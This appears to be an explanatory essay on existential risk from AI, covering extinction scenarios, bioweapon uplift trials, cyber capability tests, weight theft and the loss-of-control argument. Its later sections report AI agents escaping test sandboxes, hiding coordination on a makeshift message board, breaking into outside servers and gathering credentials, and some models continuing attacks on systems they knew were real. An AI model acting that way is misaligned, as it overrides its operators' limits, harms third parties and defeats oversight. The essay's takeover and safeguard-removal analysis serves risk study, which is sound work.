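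Vermeer's team first considered nuclear war, assuming that an AI somehow launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear states. There would still be too few to hit everyone directly or irradiate all the usable farmland. Even if the AI aimed at the places with the most to burn, the fires would send less ash into the atmosphere than the impact that killed the dinosaurs. The team concluded that some people would probably survive and could repopulate the Earth.

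Disease was harder to dismiss. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To leave only 5,000, a disease would have to spare no more than about six people in every ten million. If 1% of the world's population escaped infection, some 80 million people would live, however deadly the disease was. Vermeer's team nevertheless judged that somebody could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100% lethality, and that AI could help to spread it worldwide. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once they saw what was happening. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely, but wrote that it "cannot rule out the possibility" (quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, 2025).

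The last case was deliberate heating of the planet. The team thought ordinary climate change would not kill everyone, because people could move, to the poles if necessary. But industry can make gases that warm the Earth far more powerfully than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes, less than the weight of plastic the world produces in a year, could leave nowhere habitable. The team calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", as quoted in The Sociable, but also admits that AI's part in it is unclear. It is also hard to imagine a terrorist cell hiding an operation on that scale from international monitoring.

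The exercise therefore supported the hypothesis less than the headlines suggested. The hypothesis held in the nuclear case, but the team left the disease case open. The heating case might refute the hypothesis, although that danger exists with or without AI. Because the hypothesis includes the word "conclusively," a scenario that the team could neither confirm nor exclude does not count against it. Vermeer does not claim to have shown that AI cannot kill everyone, and writes that "it is not absurd to say it could."

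The team also worked out what an AI would need in order to succeed in any of the three cases:

1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide its actions for long enough;
4. the ability to keep running without human maintainers, since it would have to go on killing after society had begun to collapse.

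The team concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. (How an AI might acquire such an objective is a question about loss of control.) It also found that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and that each would be immensely difficult even for an actor that was trying. Someone who set out to kill everyone in a city, or to win a war, would therefore be very unlikely to kill the whole species by mistake.

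Human attackers would find parts of the list easier than an AI would, because they have hands and some of them already run armies or factories. They would struggle with the last item. A group that released a plague would have to survive it, then find and kill the remote communities that had escaped, without the fuel, transport and communications it had depended on. An AI might have the same trouble. Another sceptic in *Why They Disagree* argues that powerful AI will arrive before AI that can maintain itself, so if civilisation collapsed, the machines would stop and some humans would survive. This is a good argument for as long as AI depends on people to run the power stations, though capable robots would weaken it.

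Two remarks in the report make extinction seem more plausible. An attacker could combine several methods, so no single one would have to kill nearly everyone. A small group of survivors would also be much more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so the species might die out some time after the attack. Nobody can reliably estimate the probability of either outcome. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that every proposed cause of extinction involves events that have been very improbable historically or have never happened.

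### The reply that an AI could take its time

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies these dangers, first complained that RAND had given no reason why a more advanced AI should restrict itself to nuclear weapons, disease and heating. Picking three methods in advance means guessing at the plans of something much cleverer than the people guessing. A commenter under the post objected that even a very clever AI has a limited set of tools, and that the obvious way to refute RAND would be to describe a method that works. RAND cannot rule out methods that nobody has thought of, but the claim that an AI would think of something is not evidence either, and no study could test it.

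The Observatory also argues, more convincingly, that an AI could take control without killing everyone and cause extinction later. People who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the population. Once in control, the Observatory argues, an AI could bring about extinction "by any means and over any timespan", which would be far easier than killing everyone directly. A comment defending the post added that the AI would not need to hurry, as it would have billions of years.

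If the AI did have that control, most of the obstacles RAND describes would shrink. An isolated village that could survive an epidemic would struggle to survive a ruler that had centuries to search for it and could order people to help. But the argument assumes the hardest part, that an AI takes control of the world and keeps it. The Dutch example shows how quickly a country can give in, but the Netherlands faced an invading army as well as bombers, and the occupation lasted only five years. Whether an AI could take and keep control of the world is a separate question from whether it could build a weapon. The reply also barely applies when the attackers are people, because releasing a disease does not give them control over the survivors.

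The exchange exposes a limit of RAND's study. Vermeer's team studied "a complete wipeout of our species" and deliberately set aside global catastrophe and the collapse of society. Under that test, an attack that left 800,000 people scattered across the world counts as a failure, but it would still be an existential catastrophe if their descendants never rebuilt. So would somebody using the threat of such a weapon to subdue everyone else permanently. RAND's result gives no reassurance about either outcome, and no particular reason to expect them.

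### What happened when novices tried

It is easier to study whether AI helps people do the work than whether the result could cause extinction. The sceptic in *Why They Disagree* who doubts that states want biological weapons also says that language models offer no meaningful help beyond ordinary sources of information. The largest test of that claim in a real laboratory is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

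They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to work alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks.

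Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show whether AI helped. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and at almost every intermediate step, more of its members got that far. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the data afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests that AI probably helped a bit, though it may not have helped at all, and it is unlikely to have tripled anyone's chances.

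The trial was weaker than its size suggests because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, a true doubling of the odds of finishing had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. Experts and skilled forecasters had also overestimated the novices, predicting 12% and 27%.

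Tests on a computer gave very different results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and they often scored close to or above human experts. The exception was a long-form virology test, where novices with and without the models did about equally well. It is evidently much easier to help novices answer questions about laboratory work than to help them do it. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see someone do the work properly.

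The null result is good evidence that the mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in two months. An estimate of 1.4 doesn't support the fear that AI will multiply the number of capable attackers by ten or a hundred. But the result doesn't show that the effect was zero, and it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, because faults in the models were part of what held the novices back. On the most technical task, the models frequently gave wrong answers, and a better model would give fewer. The novices' lack of manual skill will take longer to fix. People may also get better at using AI, since two in five of the novices who had it never showed it an image of their work.

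The trial could overstate or understate what a real beginner could do with AI's help. Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them, all of which would make success more likely than it would be outside the trial. But a determined attacker could take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case. Everyone in the trial was a novice, so it also doesn't show how much AI helps trained scientists, who can tell when a model is wrong.

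### How Anthropic separates known weapons from new ones

AI developers distinguish between novices and experts in their safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| | Non-novel weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
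| What the AI does | Helps them significantly to make or obtain a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage, and to use it | Stands in for one of the few hundred leading specialists whom the team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Anthropic's planned response | Filters on the model's answers, access controls, continual testing for ways round them, and security measures | At least equally strong protections over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers on early detection |

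Any danger of extinction comes from the novel weapons in this table, but the policy's threshold for them is far below extinction. It includes any weapon whose consequences could be comparable to those of COVID-19, or worse. COVID-19 killed well under 1% of the world's people, whereas RAND's team thought that even killing 99.99% would not be enough to cause extinction. A model that crossed the novel-weapons threshold could contribute to a global catastrophe, but showing that it could help to kill everyone would take much more evidence.

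Newer models have moved closer to that threshold. In April 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the lower threshold, for non-novel weapons, because its advice was specific enough to save even experts substantial time. In June Anthropic judged that its successor, Mythos 5, still fell short on novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed. By September Anthropic had judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 also fell short on novel weapons, and it limited direct access to that model to vetted users.

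These judgements are partly precautionary. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons, but treats the model as if they could. This caution is compatible with the laboratory trial, which found only a modest benefit from models a year older. It is also sensible, because a proper experiment takes months and a new model arrives every few weeks.

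It does leave a lot to the developer's discretion. Anthropic revised the wording of the novel-weapons threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", while the new one requires the model to substitute for world-leading specialists. A model could be very useful to a weapons programme without meeting that requirement. Anthropic described the change as a clarification, but a few weeks later it found that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which sounds closer to the old wording than to the new.

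Outside reviewers have mostly criticised the process rather than the verdicts. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the judgement depends heavily on evaluations that need a lot of human labour, and found no new automated test for the novel-weapons threshold since May. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies commit in advance to smaller steps, each triggered by partial evidence, so that they are less able to explain away a worrying result. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, but doubted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that such tests would give any warning of a sudden jump in ability.

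Filters and access controls do not restrain someone who has stolen a model's weights, so Anthropic asks developers to show that such a theft would not make a catastrophic attack significantly more likely.

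## How could cyberattacks or stolen AI models lead to lasting catastrophe?

Few people argue that a cyberattack could end humanity by itself. It would damage computers and the services that depend on them, but most people would survive and still have the land, tools and knowledge to repair the damage. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The operators restored it within hours, partly by sending staff to work the switches by hand.

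AI could make much larger attacks possible. Fortune (2026) described fears of a wave of attacks on banks, power grids, hospitals and water systems, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) of AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. If attackers destroyed enough large transformers, which can take more than a year to replace, a blackout could last for months and kill a great many people. Blackouts like this in several countries at once would be a global catastrophe. Humanity could still recover, because some communities already live without a power grid and the others could eventually rebuild theirs.

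Most attackers also want something from their victims, such as money or secrets, and would gain nothing from a lasting catastrophe. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient but says it is unlikely to fundamentally change their goals.

The usual argument is therefore indirect. Weak cybersecurity makes other paths to catastrophe easier, and one of those does the lasting harm.

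### How weak cybersecurity helps other dangers

Theft of model weights is the most discussed case. Hackers could also steal weapons research that would otherwise take them years. They would still need the skill and materials to use it, and these are hard to get for biological weapons.

An attack on military command systems might do harm without the attacker controlling a weapon. In the foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a retired US Air Force general and the head of a security think tank write that policy has kept nuclear launch decisions away from AI, while armed forces are adding AI to sensing, warning and decision-support systems. An intruder who corrupted those systems might convince a government that an attack had begun, and any catastrophe would come from the war that followed.

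An AI system that can break into networks might also copy itself onto machines its operators don't control, and poor security would give it more places to run. Anthropic found that in three incidents among 141,006 test runs, a Claude model entered a real organisation's systems during a hacking exercise. Whether an AI system would try to escape for its own ends is a separate question.

### How well AI can now break into networks

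All of these routes require a person or an AI system to break into a network. The best recent evidence on this comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the results of its hardest test so far.

Zero Energy simulates the computer network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route for the models to find in earlier tests but did not plant one in this test, so a model had to find its own way through. Three OpenAI models attempted the test without human help.

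| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Never solved | – | – |

The improvement was also strikingly fast. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, did so only in April. AISI had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. It also saw the two Astra models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier tests.

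Several conditions limit what this test shows. AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching and responding, so the test does not show whether the models could have stayed hidden or caused real damage. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network was also smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had fewer ways in but less to search. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking in.

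An outside evaluation suggests that the missing security team matters. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular found that the model succeeded in 100% of its network attack simulations and 100% of its tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on evading detection, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI's network followed many standard defensive practices too, so the two evaluations may have defined a hardened target differently. The extra starting access in AISI's test may also have helped the model.

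AISI says its results support OpenAI's decision to rate both Astra models "Critical" for cybersecurity. A model meets OpenAI's definition of that level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. Neither criterion requires worldwide harm. The rating is strong evidence that AI has made skilled intrusion much easier, but it provides little information about what an intruder could do afterwards.

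### From stolen weights to wider misuse

The link between hacking and existential risk is easiest to judge by tracing a single hypothetical case, in which an attacker tries to steal the weights of a leading model.

To steal a model, an attacker has to get into the developer's systems, reach the weights and copy them out. AISI's fictional research company resembles an AI developer more than a power station does, so the Zero Energy result is some reason for concern. A real intrusion better illustrates the remaining obstacles. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through ordinary software from outside suppliers, the kind companies use for sales, personnel and IT. Cathedral said the agents had reached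 salary records, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

Anthropic confirmed that the agents had reached a limited set of systems, but said they never reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the national security implications, and Cathedral said it had kept its access to a minimum.

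Both accounts are consistent with a company whose office systems were much easier to break into than the machines that hold its models. That separation is the main defence against theft. A developer can give very few people and programs access to the weights, and can cap how fast data leaves those machines. The weights of a large model fill an enormous file, so the cap gives the security team time to notice a theft in progress. But stolen messages could help a later attacker work out which employees to bribe or deceive, and a hostile government could keep trying for years.

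The thief then needs expensive chips to run the model, though far fewer than it took to train it. Governments can restrict chip sales and make cloud companies check their customers. These measures might stop a small criminal group but would hardly affect a state that already has data centres.

Removing the safeguards is probably the easiest part. The filters that check questions and answers run on the developer's servers, so a thief can leave them out. Training also makes a model refuse certain requests, but someone with the weights can train it further until it stops refusing. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests where people or programs tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a real improvement against people who can only send the model messages, but it offers little protection against someone who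 can modify the model itself. A developer could leave dangerous material out of the training data so that a thief would have less to unlock, but this is difficult for hacking because programmers and defenders need most of the same knowledge.

Two incidents show how much control a developer would lose if its model's weights were stolen. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in April that outsiders had used a contractor's credentials to reach Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes contractors who used the same model outside their assigned work for about two weeks, without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about the contractors' access because the model was still running on systems it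 controlled. If the contractors had copied the weights, Anthropic could not have shut down their copy.

A developer can also watch for misuse of a model it hosts itself, but not of a stolen copy. Anthropic said in November 2025 that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its coding tool against roughly 30 organisations, and Smith (2025) reported the company's warning that less experienced groups could now attempt attacks on that scale. Anthropic has since blocked other misuse, including research that could have led to biological weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*.

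Misuse of a stolen model can spread only if the thief shares the model or loses it to somebody else. A spy agency would have good reason to keep a stolen model to itself, but such secrets do leak. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. The next month, the WannaCry attack used one of them to disable computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Police can shut down websites that offer a stolen model, but they cannot find every private copy.

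Wider access to a dangerous model leads to catastrophe only if someone uses it to build a weapon, start a war or seize power, and each of those has obstacles that better software does not remove. Defenders can still patch the systems an attacker would target, control dangerous materials and watch for disease outbreaks. But preventing the theft is much less expensive, because the developer has to secure only one place, while these later defenses must work against everyone who has the model.

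### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so nobody has to steal them. The chain then starts with a model that users can already run and alter. The only sure chance to break the chain is before publication, when the developer can still test the model and decide not to release it. After that, the developer cannot recall the copies people have downloaded.

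How much this matters depends on how good the published models are. The best published models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months.

A successful theft would therefore save an attacker some months of waiting, or more if the developer had not yet released the stolen model. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays that short, anyone will soon be able to download a model that hacks as well as GPT-6.2 Astra, even if OpenAI's security is perfect. No single government could easily prevent this, since the strongest open-weight models and the strongest closed ones come from different countries.

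Attackers already use open-weight models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported in November that the NCSC had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, and attributed their low cost partly to "cheap, capable open models". Open-weight models also help defenders, who can run them on private code without sending it to another company. The security firm AISLE found that freely available models could have detected several of the flaws that Anthropic highlighted when it announced Mythos Preview, though Fortune noted caveats about the comparison. If that is right, restricting the best models denies attackers less than it seems to, and defenders have less reason to wait for access.

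### Does defence win in the end?

The offence-defence balance is whether a technology makes it easier to attack or to defend for a given effort. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that when both sides invest more, this can help attackers at first and defenders later. They apply this argument to the search for software flaws.

A simple model shows how this could happen. Suppose that a company's software contains N flaws, and that attackers and defenders each have a probability p of finding any particular one, independently of each other. Defenders fix every flaw they find. Attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders don't, so the expected number of usable flaws is

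N × p × (1 − p)

With 1,000 flaws, the number changes as follows.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that attackers can use |
|---|---|
| 1% | 10 |
| 10% | 90 |
| 50% | 250 |
| 90% | 90 |
| 99% | 10 |
| 99.9% | 1 |

As both sides get better tools, the number of flaws that attackers find and defenders miss rises until each side finds half of all flaws, then falls. It has to fall a long way, because one usable flaw may be enough for an attacker. It also matters which side invests more. Out of 1,000 flaws, attackers could use 250 if each side independently found half, but only 5 if defenders found 99%.

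Defenders have started to invest heavily. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said the team behind Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in the system's core in one month (Martin, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026). AISI spent two weeks using leading models to search a test version of its own research platform for flaws, and found and fixed several real problems, including one that let attackers impersonate other users. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

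Defenders could also use mathematical proofs to check software more thoroughly than ordinary testing, which tries only some inputs. A proof that a computer has checked step by step shows that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers. This work has been extremely slow for people, who spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system core. AI that writes the proofs could make the method practical for far more software.

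If proofs like these became routine for important software, defenders would no longer have to find each flaw before attackers do, because whole classes of flaw would be gone. But each proof covers only the property and conditions it states. For instance, a proof that a program never makes a memory error does not show that the program keeps one customer's data hidden from another. These proofs also do not stop an intruder who has an employee's password. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that when AI models reached real systems during tests over the summer, most got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

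Attackers can also use AI more freely. If an attacker's AI crashes a hospital's database by mistake, the attacker may not care, but the hospital's security team has to keep it running. After a flaw is found, defenders still have to write and install a patch. Microsoft had released the relevant patch two months before WannaCry, but many organisations had not installed it. In the simple model, if a company misses one patch in twenty, attackers can still use 50 of the 1,000 flaws even when both sides find them all. New software also keeps adding flaws.

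Recent events fit the early part of this pattern better than the later part. In September the NCSC reported record patching without a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later it reported a marked rise in attacks, though the attackers were exploiting weaknesses that defenders already knew about. A dangerous transition therefore seems likely and may have begun.

Developers can shorten it by giving defenders the AI first. In the model, each side finds flaws independently, but people who use the same AI tend to find the same ones. With early access, defenders can fix many of the flaws that attackers would later have found. Anthropic tried this in April, when it gave Mythos to a small group of large technology companies to test their own products, as Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). At the current pace of open-weight models, such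 a head start lasts only months. That may be long enough for a large software company to fix its products, but probably not for every hospital and water company to install the fixes.

People could recover from a few years of frequent, expensive attacks. That period would become an existential danger only if somebody used it to do something irreversible, such as starting a war that ends civilisation or releasing an AI system that nobody can contain. Theft of model weights is the most worrying kind of attack for this reason. A company can patch its network after a break-in, but better security won't recover weights that have already spread.

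## Could people permanently lose control of AI systems?

In the argument about loss of control, an AI system works against the people who run it, and they can never stop it. This could happen without anyone stealing the model's weights, and it differs from theft, in which the thief still decides how to use them. The argument has five premises.

1. Developers build AI systems that pursue goals.
2. Some of those goals differ from what people want.
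3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with almost any goal, so the systems seek both.
4. A capable enough system could succeed.
5. People could never reverse the result.

A leading version of the argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, covers the period up to 2070. Carlsmith adds that companies will have strong incentives to build such systems, and that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive.

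### How the goals could go wrong

The first premise already describes the agents that AI companies sell. These agents work through long tasks and choose their own steps, and customers want ones that don't give up easily. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) warns that this persistence also gives a model more chances to do something unwanted. The company had paused internal access to a model trained for very long tasks after the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught.

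The second premise rests on two faults that researchers have often seen in training. Sometimes researchers reward the wrong thing. One simple agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, so it learned to put a bucket over its head. At other times the reward is right, but the agent learns the wrong goal. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but when they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

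Under the usual definitions, even a system that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned, so misalignment alone does not imply catastrophe. A catastrophe would require systems whose goals differ from ours so much that they would ruin humanity's prospects to achieve them.

The third premise rests on what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue many of the same means. An agent designing a drug and an agent preparing a lawsuit could both use money, computers and information, and neither can finish if somebody switches it off. So an agent could try to avoid being switched off even if nobody gave it that goal.

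The fourth premise often relies on a comparison with other species. Humans dominate other animals because they think and coordinate better, so a more capable AI might come to dominate humans. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), a collection from the research group AI Impacts, lists several objections. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but do not rule over them. Human dominance may owe more to culture, which stores knowledge and passes it on, than to individual intelligence. Companies are more competent than any one person, yet people mostly keep them under control.

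These are good reasons not to equate intelligence with power, but weaker reasons to expect humans to win a contest with AI, because AI systems have learned from much of what people have written and can share what they discover very quickly.

### An insider with access

Security specialists worry about insiders, people who turn against an organisation that trusts them. An AI agent working for an AI developer is in much the same position, because it may start with passwords, powerful computers and the company's own code, which an outsider would have to break in to get. Shah and colleagues therefore borrow defences against untrusted insiders. A company can give each agent only the access it needs, keep records that the agent cannot alter, and require a person to approve dangerous steps.

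Human insiders usually work alone or in small groups, while a developer may run thousands of copies of one AI model, and the copies can exchange messages faster than anybody can read them. This makes AI agents harder to supervise than employees, but they are easier to supervise in other ways. Many models write out their reasoning as they work, so investigators can read what led up to an action. The developer can also test the same model a thousand times before trusting it.

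### Useful power and world takeover

The third premise has attracted the most detailed criticism. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees that power is useful but argues that defenders of the premise conflate three claims. The table lists these claims alongside Thorstad's comparison with money.

| Claim | About AI | About people and money |
|---|---|---|
| Goal realization | Power would help AI systems to achieve many different goals | Money helps with many goals |
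| Goal pursuit | Many AI systems are likely to seek power | Most people work for pay, but few would rob a bank |
| Catastrophic goal pursuit | Many AI systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently | Hardly anyone tries to rule the world |

The first claim is about what would help an agent, and the second is about what the agent will do. The first can be true when the second is false, because agents usually care about more than one thing. Thorstad could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Only the third claim implies an existential catastrophe, and Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments do not establish that claim.

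The informal arguments rely on examples from very simple systems, like the bucket and the keys. Language models understand far more about what people want. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone alive tumours so it can run more trials. Thorstad suggested this plan to GPT-4o, now an old model, which refused and explained that its aim would be to save lives and end suffering.

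The formal arguments use mathematics to show that most goals favour power. The best known comes from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), which defines an agent's power in a situation s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over the goals the agent might have. Power therefore measures how well the agent could do in future, on average across those goals.

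The paper proves that, for most goals, a situation with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer. Suppose an agent cares only about where it ends up, and it can end up switched off or in any of nine other states. If ten different rewards are assigned to these outcomes at random, being switched off has a one in ten chance of getting the highest reward, so nine in ten of the possible goals favour staying on.

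Thorstad's most original objection replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had 91 states in the simple example, 91 goals in 100 would favour going there. Either this reasoning works, and people could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would see that counting sheep is much like being switched off, and the number of options is a poor guide to what it will choose.

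Real goals also aren't chosen at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her across, but a decent person's upbringing makes them likely to prefer helping, and training could do the same for an AI. Besides, the theorem is mainly about avoiding shutdown. The researchers who proved it only conjecture that agents would go on to take resources from everybody else. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow points out that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

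Thorstad is right about the theorem. It shows what most possible goals would favour, but the danger depends on which goals training actually produces.

### A reply to Thorstad

A defender can give up the theorem and keep most of the argument, because Carlsmith's relevant premise is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways, not that a wide range of AI systems will seek enormous power. If companies train thousands of systems, a single one with enough ability might be sufficient.

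The defender can also explain why such a system would want so much power, even if it doesn't value power for its own sake. Suppose that it has a goal it can always pursue further, and that people will switch it off if they discover what it is doing. People are then the main threat to its goal, and they remain a threat until none of them can ever switch it off. This explanation works only for goals without a natural end. An agent that wants the answer to one question, for example, has no further use for power once it has the answer.

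Thorstad's appeal to moral understanding is easier to attack, because an agent can know that something is wrong and do it anyway. GPT-4o only described what it would do, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, "Yet goal solution." Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered passwords and access that might be useful to the group.

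In Thorstad's comparison, these agents robbed the bank. Their behavior is good evidence that some AI systems, under some conditions, will seek power they have no right to, but because everything they did served a test, it isn't evidence that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity. The disagreement is now largely about whether more capable systems will have better scruples or will only be able to do more.

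### What agents did in July 2026

OpenAI had asked several models to solve very difficult hacking problems, including 198 that none of its models had solved before. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions and used a shared software store as a message board to trade discoveries and divide up the work.

The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. The figures come from an outside investigation by two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. METR describes the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*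 (2026).

The agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. Other agents gained full administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Most already had the correct answers, but they had read online that the test also checked how answers were obtained. OpenAI later found that its version of the test made no such check, so the extra attacks did not improve their scores.

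Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. OpenAI (2026) says that it deactivated and encrypted the research model mainly responsible, and restricted access to it. OpenAI was much slower to detect the activity. One of its teams had noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not understand what had caused it. They had the software store rebuilt, which erased the message board, but the agents soon made another.

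OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair, but it was far from a permanent loss of control. The agents interfered with each other, drew attention to themselves and ran on machines that the company could switch off. However, about eight weeks passed between the first unauthorised internet access and the day OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, and a system with a longer-term aim could have made better use of that time.

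The news prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, and it found the three intrusions into real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were told they had no internet access. They did have access, because somebody had set up the tests wrongly, so the models mistook real systems for part of the exercise.

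The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. The newest, an unreleased research model, stopped.

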